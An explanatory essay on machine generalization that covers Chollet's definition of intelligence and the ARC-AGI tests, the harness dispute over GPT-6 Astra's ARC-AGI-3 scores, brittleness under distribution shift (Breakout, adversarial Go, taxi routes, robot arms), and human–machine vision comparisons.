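Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with numbers on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails when the learner later gets −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A learner that had stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have answered correctly, although storing them would have seemed wasteful beforehand.

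To illustrate the effect of the denominator, suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both have priors of 0.2. One needs 0.1 units of experience and the other needs 0.4. A test of final skill alone would rate them equally, but the fraction is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2 for the quick learner and 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1 for the slow one.

Like Legg and Hutter's score, Chollet's depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. Legg and Hutter count whatever an agent achieves, wherever the ability came from, while Chollet gives little credit for abilities a system already had. He also rejects a single scale for all possible minds and recommends judging AI on tasks that matter to people. That is a sensible way to find out whether machines can do what people do, but it cannot show whether people or machines are more versatile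 overall.

Both formulas give every system a number, so they tend to make differences between minds look like differences in degree. Chollet explicitly calls general intelligence a spectrum. A system like MYCIN is an exception, because it could not learn and so would score zero on Chollet's measure.

### The ARC tests

In 2019, Chollet turned his definition into a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, all the loose blocks might fall to the bottom. The test taker must then apply the rule to a new grid and get the result exactly right. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas about objects, simple geometry, small numbers and goals, which Chollet thinks people have from birth. He kept some puzzles secret so developers could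 not train on them.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and competitions. In the first competition, held in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5% by continuing to train a neural network on each puzzle's own examples.

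ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. More than 400 untrained people tried them, and at least some people could solve each puzzle. But Margondai and colleagues report that only 62% of 13,405 human attempts succeeded, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. The leading AI models scored under 5% at first. The winner of that year's competition reached 24% with a small model and a large supply of artificial practice puzzles.

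Commercial models have since made rapid progress on both tests. The foundation credits reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It reports that language models that don't do this still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after developers had spent years making them bigger. This evidence suggests that size alone was not enough, and that developers closed much of the gap by changing how the models used what they had learned, without building a different kind of machine.

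The foundation also suspects that some of the progress came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts, repeating this millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model referred to the colors by the numbers that ARC files use, such as 3 for green, though the prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained the numbers. This strongly suggests that ARC puzzles were in its training data, though it does not show how much they helped.

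### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't matter. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and later levels build on what the player worked out earlier. Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. Of the 135 games, 110 are private. The foundation made these harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

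The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. For many games, six or more did. The 100% therefore means that some people can solve each game, and that result was guaranteed because the foundation revised or dropped the games that people could not solve. People would presumably do worse on games chosen because another species could solve them.

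The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation takes a typical successful person as the standard, divides that person's number of actions by the AI system's, and squares the result. If the person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system gets 25% for the level. If the system needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a system can earn only a little extra credit for beating the human standard.

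Under this strict rule, a system that finished every level of every game with three times as many actions as the human standard would score only 11%. At release, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10%. The models were very far from human efficiency, but a score of 0.50% does not mean that a model solved only one game in 200.

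### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The harness also determines what the model retains from earlier turns.

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses it when it grows long. Playing with the Standard harness is a bit like playing a game while forgetting your thoughts after every move and relying on a notepad, so you may reopen a door that killed you if you didn't write that down.

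In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long records improved scores. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed all six levels with these settings.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Astra's 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW criticizes the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison on that harness is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

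Astra's score on the Standard harness is better for comparing it with models from other companies, since all the models play under the same conditions. For comparing Astra with people, there is a good case for using its higher score. The people in the foundation's testing center kept their memories between moves, as they should in any test of human versatility.

The foundation has good reason to be wary of harnesses, though. It once tested one that researchers had built around a few of the public games. That harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. Much of the intelligence in the successful run came from the researchers. ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter as adding memory but no advice about the games, so this criticism does not apply to it in the same way.

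Astra's result is strong evidence about how well machines can learn new rules. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. Astra described the workings of unfamiliar games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for keeping track of them. Months earlier, the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper had said that AI reasoning was tied to what a model already knew about a subject, whereas human reasoning was not. In March the gap between people and machines in these games looked like one of kind, but by September it looked like a gap of degree that had nearly closed.

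But the test measures only part of what Chollet's formula requires. It counts the actions a player takes in the game, but not what the player learned beforehand. A model may have practiced on a vast number of similar games, and keeping the real ones secret does not prevent that. Chollet argues that evolution did not give people a comparable head start, because it passes on very little information through DNA, so people cannot be born with much knowledge that other primates lack. If he is right, people get far more out of each unit of experience than language models do, even where both need about the same number of moves.

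### Whether people are general

The comparison so far has taken human versatility as the standard, but some researchers think human intelligence is less general than people suppose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we can hold very little in working memory, read slowly, and quickly lose skills we don't use. They think it is arbitrary to define general intelligence by what one species does well, and ask why apes should not be the standard. Chollet adds that people are good at packing flat shapes together, worse with solid ones, and practically helpless in four dimensions.

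In a public exchange that began in late 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that human intelligence is highly specialized. LeCun said it only seems general because we cannot conceive of most of the problems we are unable to solve. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said any finite mind has to specialize to some extent, but brains can still learn an extremely wide range of things.

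The following February, LeCun and three co-authors developed the case for specialization in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that AI that can do everything a person can do is a poor goal. They would rather have systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people can't. This gives up less generality than the title suggests. A system that could learn to outdo people at surgery, plumbing and law would be very versatile, even if each trained copy did only one of those jobs. Their disagreement with Hassabis seems to be partly about words, since both sides accept that no mind can do everything and that the ability to learn is what matters.

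The best reply to the claim that people are narrow comes from the history of engineering. A falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can descend miles below the surface. People have flown faster and gone deeper, though their ancestors were adapted to neither the air nor the deep sea. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* makes this argument on the If Anyone Builds It website, which supports a book about the dangers of advanced AI. The article concedes that people are not universal and that nobody has a mature theory of generality, but it says the question to ask is how much a mind can learn, not how much it already knows. Some methods are plainly more general than others. Deep Blue's method could only play chess, while a variant of the first program to master the board game Go also broke records at chess and did very well at Atari video games.

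This weakens Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about hostile environments. The bottom of the sea would quickly kill an unprotected person, but a submarine carries ordinary air down with it, so its crew can work there. People managed this without changing their bodies, by learning enough about pressure and steel to bring their own environment with them, and no whale has done anything comparable on land.

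Building submarines, however, took many people working over generations with books and tools. Chollet notes that people are more general when they pool their efforts, though still far from universal. A comparison that credits humanity with its submarines should also credit AI systems with their tools, saved notes and the other copies of themselves they can work with. A lone person with no equipment would be the fairer match for a language model without a harness.

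Even on those terms, people have one advantage that matters for long projects. Astra could keep track of what it had learned for the length of a game, but an engineer has to do so over a career. If she spends ten years on submarines, she keeps most of what she learns and builds on it. Margondai and colleagues report that language models in use lack this kind of continual learning, and that training them on one thing after another tends to make them forget the earlier material.

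## Brittleness: why a trained system fails when conditions change

A system can retain everything it learned in training and still fail at a familiar task because something around the task has changed. The spam filter that threw away a pharmacy's orders had lost nothing it learned, but it failed because training checks only some of a system's behavior.

Training aims to make a network's average error on the training examples as small as possible:

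average error = Σ P(x, y) × loss(f(x), y)

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the right answer. The system's answer is f(x), and the loss is a number that grows as that answer gets worse. P(x, y) is how often the input and the answer occur together in training, and Σ means adding up the results for every pair. If an input never occurs in training, P is zero for every pair that contains it, so the system's answer to it doesn't affect the total. Two networks can therefore give the same answers to every training example and different answers to all other inputs. A network's structure influences its answers outside the training cases, but training never compares those answers with the right ones.

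### How a shortcut survives training

Suppose a farmer wants a program that spots sick chickens in photographs. Half the birds in the training photographs are sick, and most of the sick ones are in the isolation pen, which has a blue wall. In these photographs, calling a bird sick whenever the wall is blue is right 95% of the time, while judging by the bird's posture, a real symptom, is right 85% of the time. The wall is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in general.

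Training favors the wall because following it leaves fewer errors than following the posture. If the two cues go wrong independently, the wall is right in 77% of the photographs where they disagree, so the program does best on the training set by following the wall every time. Taking the posture into account as well can change how confident the program should be, but it doesn't change which answer is best.

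Later the farmer repaints some pens, and in 10% of new photographs the color of the wall has nothing to do with the bird's health. The program still gets 95% of the other photographs right, but only half of these, so its overall score is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

A program that judged by posture would score 85%. Anyone comparing the two scores would keep the program that judges by walls, even though it misjudges half the birds in the repainted pens. The posture program scores higher only when more than 22% of the photographs come from repainted pens. The same arithmetic applies to the training set, so adding a few photographs from repainted pens would not stop the program from relying on walls unless something else in the picture showed which pens the farmer had repainted.

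### Four ways for conditions to change

A distribution of inputs and answers splits into parts in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

P(y given x) is the probability that y is the right answer when the input is x. Researchers name most shifts after the part that changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | A program that learned road signs by day meets the same signs at night. |
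| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Flu becomes rarer in summer but causes the same symptoms. |
| Concept drift | P(y given x) | Often P(x) | A government lowers its duty-free limit from $200 to $100, so a $150 parcel now owes duty. |
| Adversarial shift | An opponent chooses a new distribution Q to make Σ Q(x, y) × loss(f(x), y) as large as possible | Whatever the opponent cannot alter | A spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. |

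*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes covariate shift as a common assumption in research on how trained systems handle changed conditions. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to the correct outputs stays the same. This makes the test fair, because a system that learned the rule should still succeed.

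Label shift, here a change in how common a disease is, can make a program's positive results less reliable even if the disease and the program stay the same. Suppose a program flags 90% of patients with flu and 10% of patients without it. If 30% of all patients have flu, 79% of flagged patients have it. If only 1% of all patients have flu, that figure falls to 8%.

The type of shift sometimes depends on how much information the system uses. If the spam filter looks only for the word "prescription", moving it to a pharmacy causes concept drift, because the word that used to indicate junk now indicates an order. If it reads whole messages, the move may cause only a covariate shift, because the full text might be enough to tell whether a message is junk in either office.

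Adversarial shift is the harshest kind because an opponent can exploit the system's weakness every time. A dealer who wanted to sell sick chickens would photograph them all in front of a white wall, and the farmer's program would pass nearly all of them as healthy.

### A moved paddle and an odd way of playing Go

In the video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a neural network called A3C on the standard game and then moved the paddle up a few pixels. With the paddle moved, A3C averaged 0.6 points per game when it had only the picture, and 11.1 when the researchers also labeled the objects on the screen. The game was still playable, since the researchers' own program averaged 41.4 points with the moved paddle and 36.3 on the standard game.

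A3C had learned which way to move for each arrangement of the screen, and raising the paddle made every screen slightly unfamiliar. The rival program had learned local rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball meets a brick, and planned its moves from them. Those rules still held when the paddle was higher. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so nobody can calculate how far its score fell. They also had an interest in the result, though they averaged A3C's two best training runs out of five, which if anything raised its score.

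KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Its losses therefore can't be put down to general weakness, as poor play on a changed screen might be. They trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. After they fixed that weakness and trained again, the new attacker exploited KataGo's tendency to let a large ring of its own stones come under threat and then fail to save it.

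This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays much better than any human. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts who learned its trick could beat several of the best Go programs without a computer's help.

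KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and two copies of a strong program have little reason to build such positions. That at least is the explanation that Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, consider most likely after testing three defenses:

| Defense | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Start some training games from positions taken from the attack | KataGo never lost to the original attacker. After more training, costing 8% of the computing spent on the defense, the attacker won 92% of games. |
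| Alternate nine rounds of training between attacker and defender | The final defender beat the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games. |
| Replace KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design | The new program also lost to ring attacks. |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The differences are slight to a human player, and beginners can learn the defense easily. The defended programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. However, the defenses made attacks less reliable when KataGo searched more deeply. The contest also favored the attackers, because each could keep training against an opponent that could not learn from losing.

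### The taxi model that lost its place

A system can also fail at something it seems to have learned. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was an origin, a destination and a list of turns, and the network had to predict the next turn without being given a street map.

Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

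Vafa and colleagues pieced together the street map that the networks' routes implied. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. The networks were good at finding routes until the researchers forced them to take detours, and then their performance broke down. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

This conclusion looks wrong for at least one of the networks. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map inside the network trained on random routes. Almost every intersection had its own recognizable pattern of activity. The researchers then replaced the pattern for the taxi's current position with the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn led to the destination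 in at least one trial.

The network fails because it loses track of where the taxi is. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns, which causes little trouble as long as the pattern for the current intersection is strong. In the detour test, the researchers overrode three quarters of the network's choices with the legal turn it had rated least likely. After dozens of these turns, the taxi was still far from its destination, which had rarely happened in training. In this situation, the pattern for the taxi's true position became weak, and the pattern for another intersection could overpower it. The network then chose a turn that was legal at the other intersection but not at the real one. It made an illegal turn on 25.6% of the detour rides. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern, the network's turns were legal far more often.

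A network without a coherent map would differ in kind from an experienced driver, who has one. A network with a good map but a weak signal for its position differs in degree, because it has the same sort of map as the driver but uses it less reliably, and a stronger signal narrows the gap. The illegal turns are consistent with both explanations, so researchers had to examine the network's mechanism to tell them apart.

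### Robot arms in a rearranged scene

The experiments on games and taxis used systems built for one task. Newer robot-control models are broader, since they turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. By 2025 many of them succeeded more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that these scores meant little, because the test tasks were the training tasks with the objects moved by amounts too small to see.

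*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models after changing one feature of the scene at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of four models completed.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Objects added or moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
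| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. That is fair for a different tabletop, but less so for the camera, which they moved up to twice its usual distance from the scene or a long way around it. The bottle and the basket stayed in their usual places, though, so the task itself was no harder.

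The models seem to cope fairly well with reworded instructions because the words have little effect on what the arm does. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where it had always been asked for the alphabet soup in training, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup.

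Zhou and colleagues found a cruder form of the same thing. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they took the salad dressing away, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. As with the farmer's blue wall, the look of the scene had been enough to predict the right movement in training, so a model could reach a very low average error without using the instruction or checking that the bottle was there.

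A system can therefore score well after a change for two reasons. It may have understood that the change doesn't matter, or it may never have used the thing that changed. Researchers can tell these apart only by also making a change that should matter, such as asking for the tomato sauce.

### One large number

Language models can fail in a similar way on unfamiliar values. Most of them are transformers, networks that give each item in the input a certain weight when working out what comes next. The network computes a score z for each item and converts the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

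weight of item j = e^(z_j) / Σ e^(z_k)

The weights add up to 1, and they change very quickly with the scores. Among ten items, one whose score is 4 higher than every other gets at least about 86% of the weight. If its score is 8 higher, it gets at least about 99.7%.

Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small transformers to detect whether every number in a list was positive. Nearly all the training numbers were between −3 and 3, and the transformers did well on new lists of such numbers. But when a list included 70, the network put almost all the weight on it and classified the whole list as positive, even though other numbers were negative. The networks could tell positive from negative when given the numbers individually. As with the taxi, they had the information they needed, but an unusual input stopped them from using it properly.

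Naim and colleagues' tests of larger models only partly support their claim that the failure is not a matter of scale. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, failed on unusual numbers when given only five worked examples. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, did better on them. Further training on the task also taught the smaller Llama to handle large numbers. Neither model could handle longer lists. Both date from 2024, so the results are better evidence about the mechanism than about what the best models can do now.

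To address the cause they had found, Naim and colleagues replaced softmax with a formula in which the weights grow more slowly, and their small transformers improved substantially. Many existing alternatives to softmax had given no consistent improvement.

### What makes systems less brittle

The obvious remedy is to train on more varied cases. Fei and colleagues did this with more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes, and the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT rose from 67.9% to 79.5% across all the changed tasks. With the camera moved, it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with the arm starting in a different position, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

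Other researchers have since largely solved the problem of the arm's starting position by giving extra weight in training to prediction errors that bear on the arm's movements. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) completed 96.2% of the tasks in which the arm started elsewhere, and 87.8% of the changed tasks overall. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of the objects remain a problem.

The best model in Fei and colleagues' original comparison completed 69.6% of the changed tasks, so the 87.8% reported in *ΔWAM* is a lot of progress in a year. But the newer model still fails nearly seven times as often on changed tasks (12.2%) as on unchanged ones (1.8%). *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar ratio for a different model that had no extra training on altered scenes. It completed 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of the changed ones.

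Improvements also tend to be uneven. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), a new training method helped one model most when the camera moved and another most when the arm's position changed. Each model improved on six of the seven kinds of change, but the exception differed.

Improving a system's overall performance at its task is a less dependable remedy. It helped Llama with large numbers, but KataGo was far better than any human at Go and still had a weakness that an amateur could have avoided.

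More computing at the time of use helps, but only modestly. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move instead of 4,096, more than 2,000 times as many, the attacker's win rate dropped to 72%. This is probably because KataGo's search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so the network's errors about rings can distort the search too.

### Whether the boundary disappears or only moves

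In one experiment, training on a wide enough range of rules nearly eliminated the drop in performance outside that range. Goddard and colleagues trained small transformers to work out a rule from up to 50 examples. Each rule multiplies ten numbers by ten fixed weights and adds the results, and the weights can be pictured as an arrow in ten-dimensional space. They trained each network only on arrows within a certain angle of a chosen arrow, then tested it on others. When the angle was well below 120°, the networks did well on new rules within their range and worse outside it. When it was about 120° or more, they did about equally well on every rule, including some whose arrows pointed almost the opposite way from the chosen one.

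So enough variety can fairly abruptly turn a specialist into a generalist. In Adler's terms, this would be a superficial difference in kind, with the variety of the training rules as the underlying quantity. But in ten dimensions, the 120° threshold covers about 94% of all possible directions. When the researchers added noise to the examples, the threshold rose to about 135°, which covers more than 99%. Mastering the missing rules was still an achievement, because they were the ones least like those in training, but the networks had first practiced on most of the family. Every rule in the family also had the same simple form.

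Outside such tidy families, the boundary has mostly moved but not disappeared. Zhou and colleagues measured this by gradually shifting an object from its usual place. For two of their models, success fell to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 units. A stronger model, π0.5, which had more varied training data, lasted until about 0.4 units before its success also fell to zero. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's picture of expert systems, this is a plateau twice as wide that still ends in a cliff.

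For a warehouse robot, working across a wide enough range of conditions may well be as good as working in all of them, since the owner can keep the warehouse much as it was in training. This argument is less convincing in open environments. Goddard and colleagues doubt that any training set could include everything, because there will always be tasks that nobody has met before. The argument fails against an opponent who can search for conditions the system can't handle. Covering 99% of ordinary cases only makes that search longer, and for KataGo the search took little compute.

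Learning at the time of use is the most promising way around this, because the system then doesn't need the old rules to hold. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games this way, and a model that can do that should be able to adapt when a paddle is a few pixels higher. But those games waited for each move and let the player experiment. A system that learns this way can handle conditions outside its training if it detects the change and has time to experiment before a mistake does serious harm.

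## People and machines on the same changed task

A robot arm that misses a bottle after someone moves the camera is brittle, but its failure shows a difference between robots and people only if people cope better with the same change. People obviously do when reaching for a bottle, but it is harder to guess how they compare with machines on blurred photographs or unfamiliar puzzles. Researchers therefore have to test both on the same tasks, and the results depend heavily on how they set up the test.

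### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a school sets a pupil and a language model the same fifty sums. The pupil hears the instructions once and has a minute to answer aloud, while the model gets worked examples and can write out its steps. The model will win, but the school will learn very little about which is better at arithmetic. A fair test gives both equivalent instructions, enough time, similar practice and a suitable way of answering.

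In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied an old distinction from the study of language and the mind. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they actually do on a given occasion. A person who knows how to spell "necessary" may still mistype it. Firestone argued that researchers should make the same allowance for machines, and should give people and machines the same limits where they can. For example, a network may react to changes in an image that are too faint for people to see. People who ignore those changes may just have weaker eyesight, not a better understanding of the picture.

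The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two ways of judging language models unfairly by human standards. One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when something incidental, such as the wording of the question, caused it to fail. The other is to dismiss a success because the model reached the answer differently from a person. Saying that Naim and colleagues' transformers couldn't tell positive numbers from negative ones would be the first mistake, because they could when given the numbers one at a time. But an ability is of little use to a model's users if the model fails under every condition they will ever meet.

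Experience is the hardest thing to equalize between people and machines. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people have no finite training set that a researcher could inspect, so nobody can say exactly which pictures are new to them. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) write in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that even when people seem to learn from a few examples, they draw on a lifetime of noticing regularities in the world.

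The choice of test items can also favor one side. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) gives an example from research on how little of a picture people need to recognize an object. The experimenters cropped or coarsened photographs step by step until most people failed. At that last step, people's recognition rate fell by 71 percentage points on average, while the rate for computer programs fell by only 14. The experimenters concluded that human vision relies on features that the programs did not use. But they had chosen the pictures by finding the point at which people failed. When other researchers chose pictures by finding where a neural network failed, the network's recognition rate fell more than people's did.

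### Spoiled photographs

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, took more care than most researchers to compare people and networks fairly. They showed people each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. The noise limited the brain's chance to go over the picture again, because the networks could not do so. People then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. The networks had learned 1,000 finer categories, including over a hundred breeds of dog, so the researchers added up a network's probabilities for all the breeds and counted the total toward "dog".

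The networks did better on low-contrast photographs when the researchers saved the files in a format that loses no detail. The researchers therefore tested three people on the new files, and their scores improved too, by an average of 2.68 percentage points.

The experiments covered twelve distortions, including blur, rotation, low contrast and random noise, in 82,880 trials. The three networks, which had trained on ordinary photographs, did about as well as people when only the colors changed. People did better on every other distortion, slightly for low contrast and by a larger margin for blur, rotation and noise. With strong noise, one network called almost everything a bottle, whereas people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

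Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted photographs. Each network far outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on, but this training rarely helped with other distortions. Networks trained on eight distortions scored 11 to 14% on a kind of noise left out of their training, where guessing would have scored about 6%. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%. The eight distortions included a similar kind of noise. One of the two kinds turned random pixels black or white, and the other made each pixel randomly lighter or darker. They look much alike to people, although the researchers only checked informally that people cope equally well with both.

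Geirhos and colleagues remarked that people can recognize objects through a shower of confetti even if they have never seen falling confetti before. In 2018, networks seemed to lack this ability altogether. The researchers did not claim to know whether the cause was the networks' design, training method or training images.

### How the gap in accuracy closed

Three years later, training pictures looked like the main cause of the gap, because adding more of them helped more than newer designs did. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people and 52 models on 17 tests, which added sketches, silhouettes and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on about a million pictures, got 55.9% right. A vision transformer trained on 14 million got 73.3%, above the human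 average, and Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million, got 82.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that people might have done better with more than the fifth of a second they had to look at each picture. A bigger problem is that huge collections of web pictures include many blurred and grainy ones, so a network trained on them may have been trained on the distortions in the test, as the specialist networks of 2018 were.

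*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) dealt with both objections. The researchers invented six distortions so artificial that they hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They showed 19 students each picture for two and a half seconds and paid them a bonus for good scores. They also tested 58 vision models, plus the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models matched or beat the best people.

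This is good evidence that machines can now cope with distortions that are new to them. It doesn't show that they are better than people in general, because Li and colleagues deliberately included distortions that are hard for human vision, and people might have done better than the machines on a different six. But GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024, so the test is unlikely to overstate what today's machines can do.

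### Failing on the same pictures

Two students can each get 80% on an exam while missing entirely different questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a measure called error consistency to find out whether two observers tend to fail on the same items:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

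p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Suppose two observers each get 80% of 100 pictures right, and they agree on 74. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures, so their error consistency is

(0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19

Each observer misses 20 pictures, and they miss 7 of the same ones, compared with the 4 expected by chance. The result would be 1 if they missed exactly the same 20 pictures and −0.25 if they never missed the same picture.

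The maximum possible error consistency is lower when the two accuracies differ. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. Even if a network at 54% missed every picture that a person at 75% missed, the two would still disagree on 21% of the pictures, and their error consistency could not exceed 0.56. A low figure therefore has to be compared with the maximum possible at those accuracies.

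Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 networks and found that agreement about which pictures were hard was even higher among the networks than among people. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that gave an object the surface texture of something else. The researchers inferred that people and networks were probably using very different strategies.

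The measure is better at ruling out a shared strategy than at establishing one. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two programs that sort a list by different methods but always produce the same result. Careless slips push the measure toward zero because they fall on random pictures, so the sensible standard for a machine is the consistency between one person and another rather than a perfect 1.

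The 2021 experiments showed that accuracy and humanlike errors can come apart. The table gives results for five of the 52 models.

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | About 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
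| SWSL | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |

ResNet-50 made far more errors than Noisy Student, the most accurate model, but its errors were more like people's. The most humanlike errors came from CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text from the web. Greater accuracy went with more humanlike errors on only five of the 17 tests, including those using sketches and silhouettes.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether networks make similar errors because of their design or their training. On line drawings, two networks of different design trained on the same photographs had an error consistency of 0.68. Two networks of the same design, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs repainted in the style of paintings, had only 0.10. The pair with the same training was more consistent on all five tests, though only slightly on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67). Some of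 the difference between people's errors and networks' errors may therefore come from experience rather than design. Researchers cannot test this directly, because they cannot limit a child's visual experience to a million still photographs.

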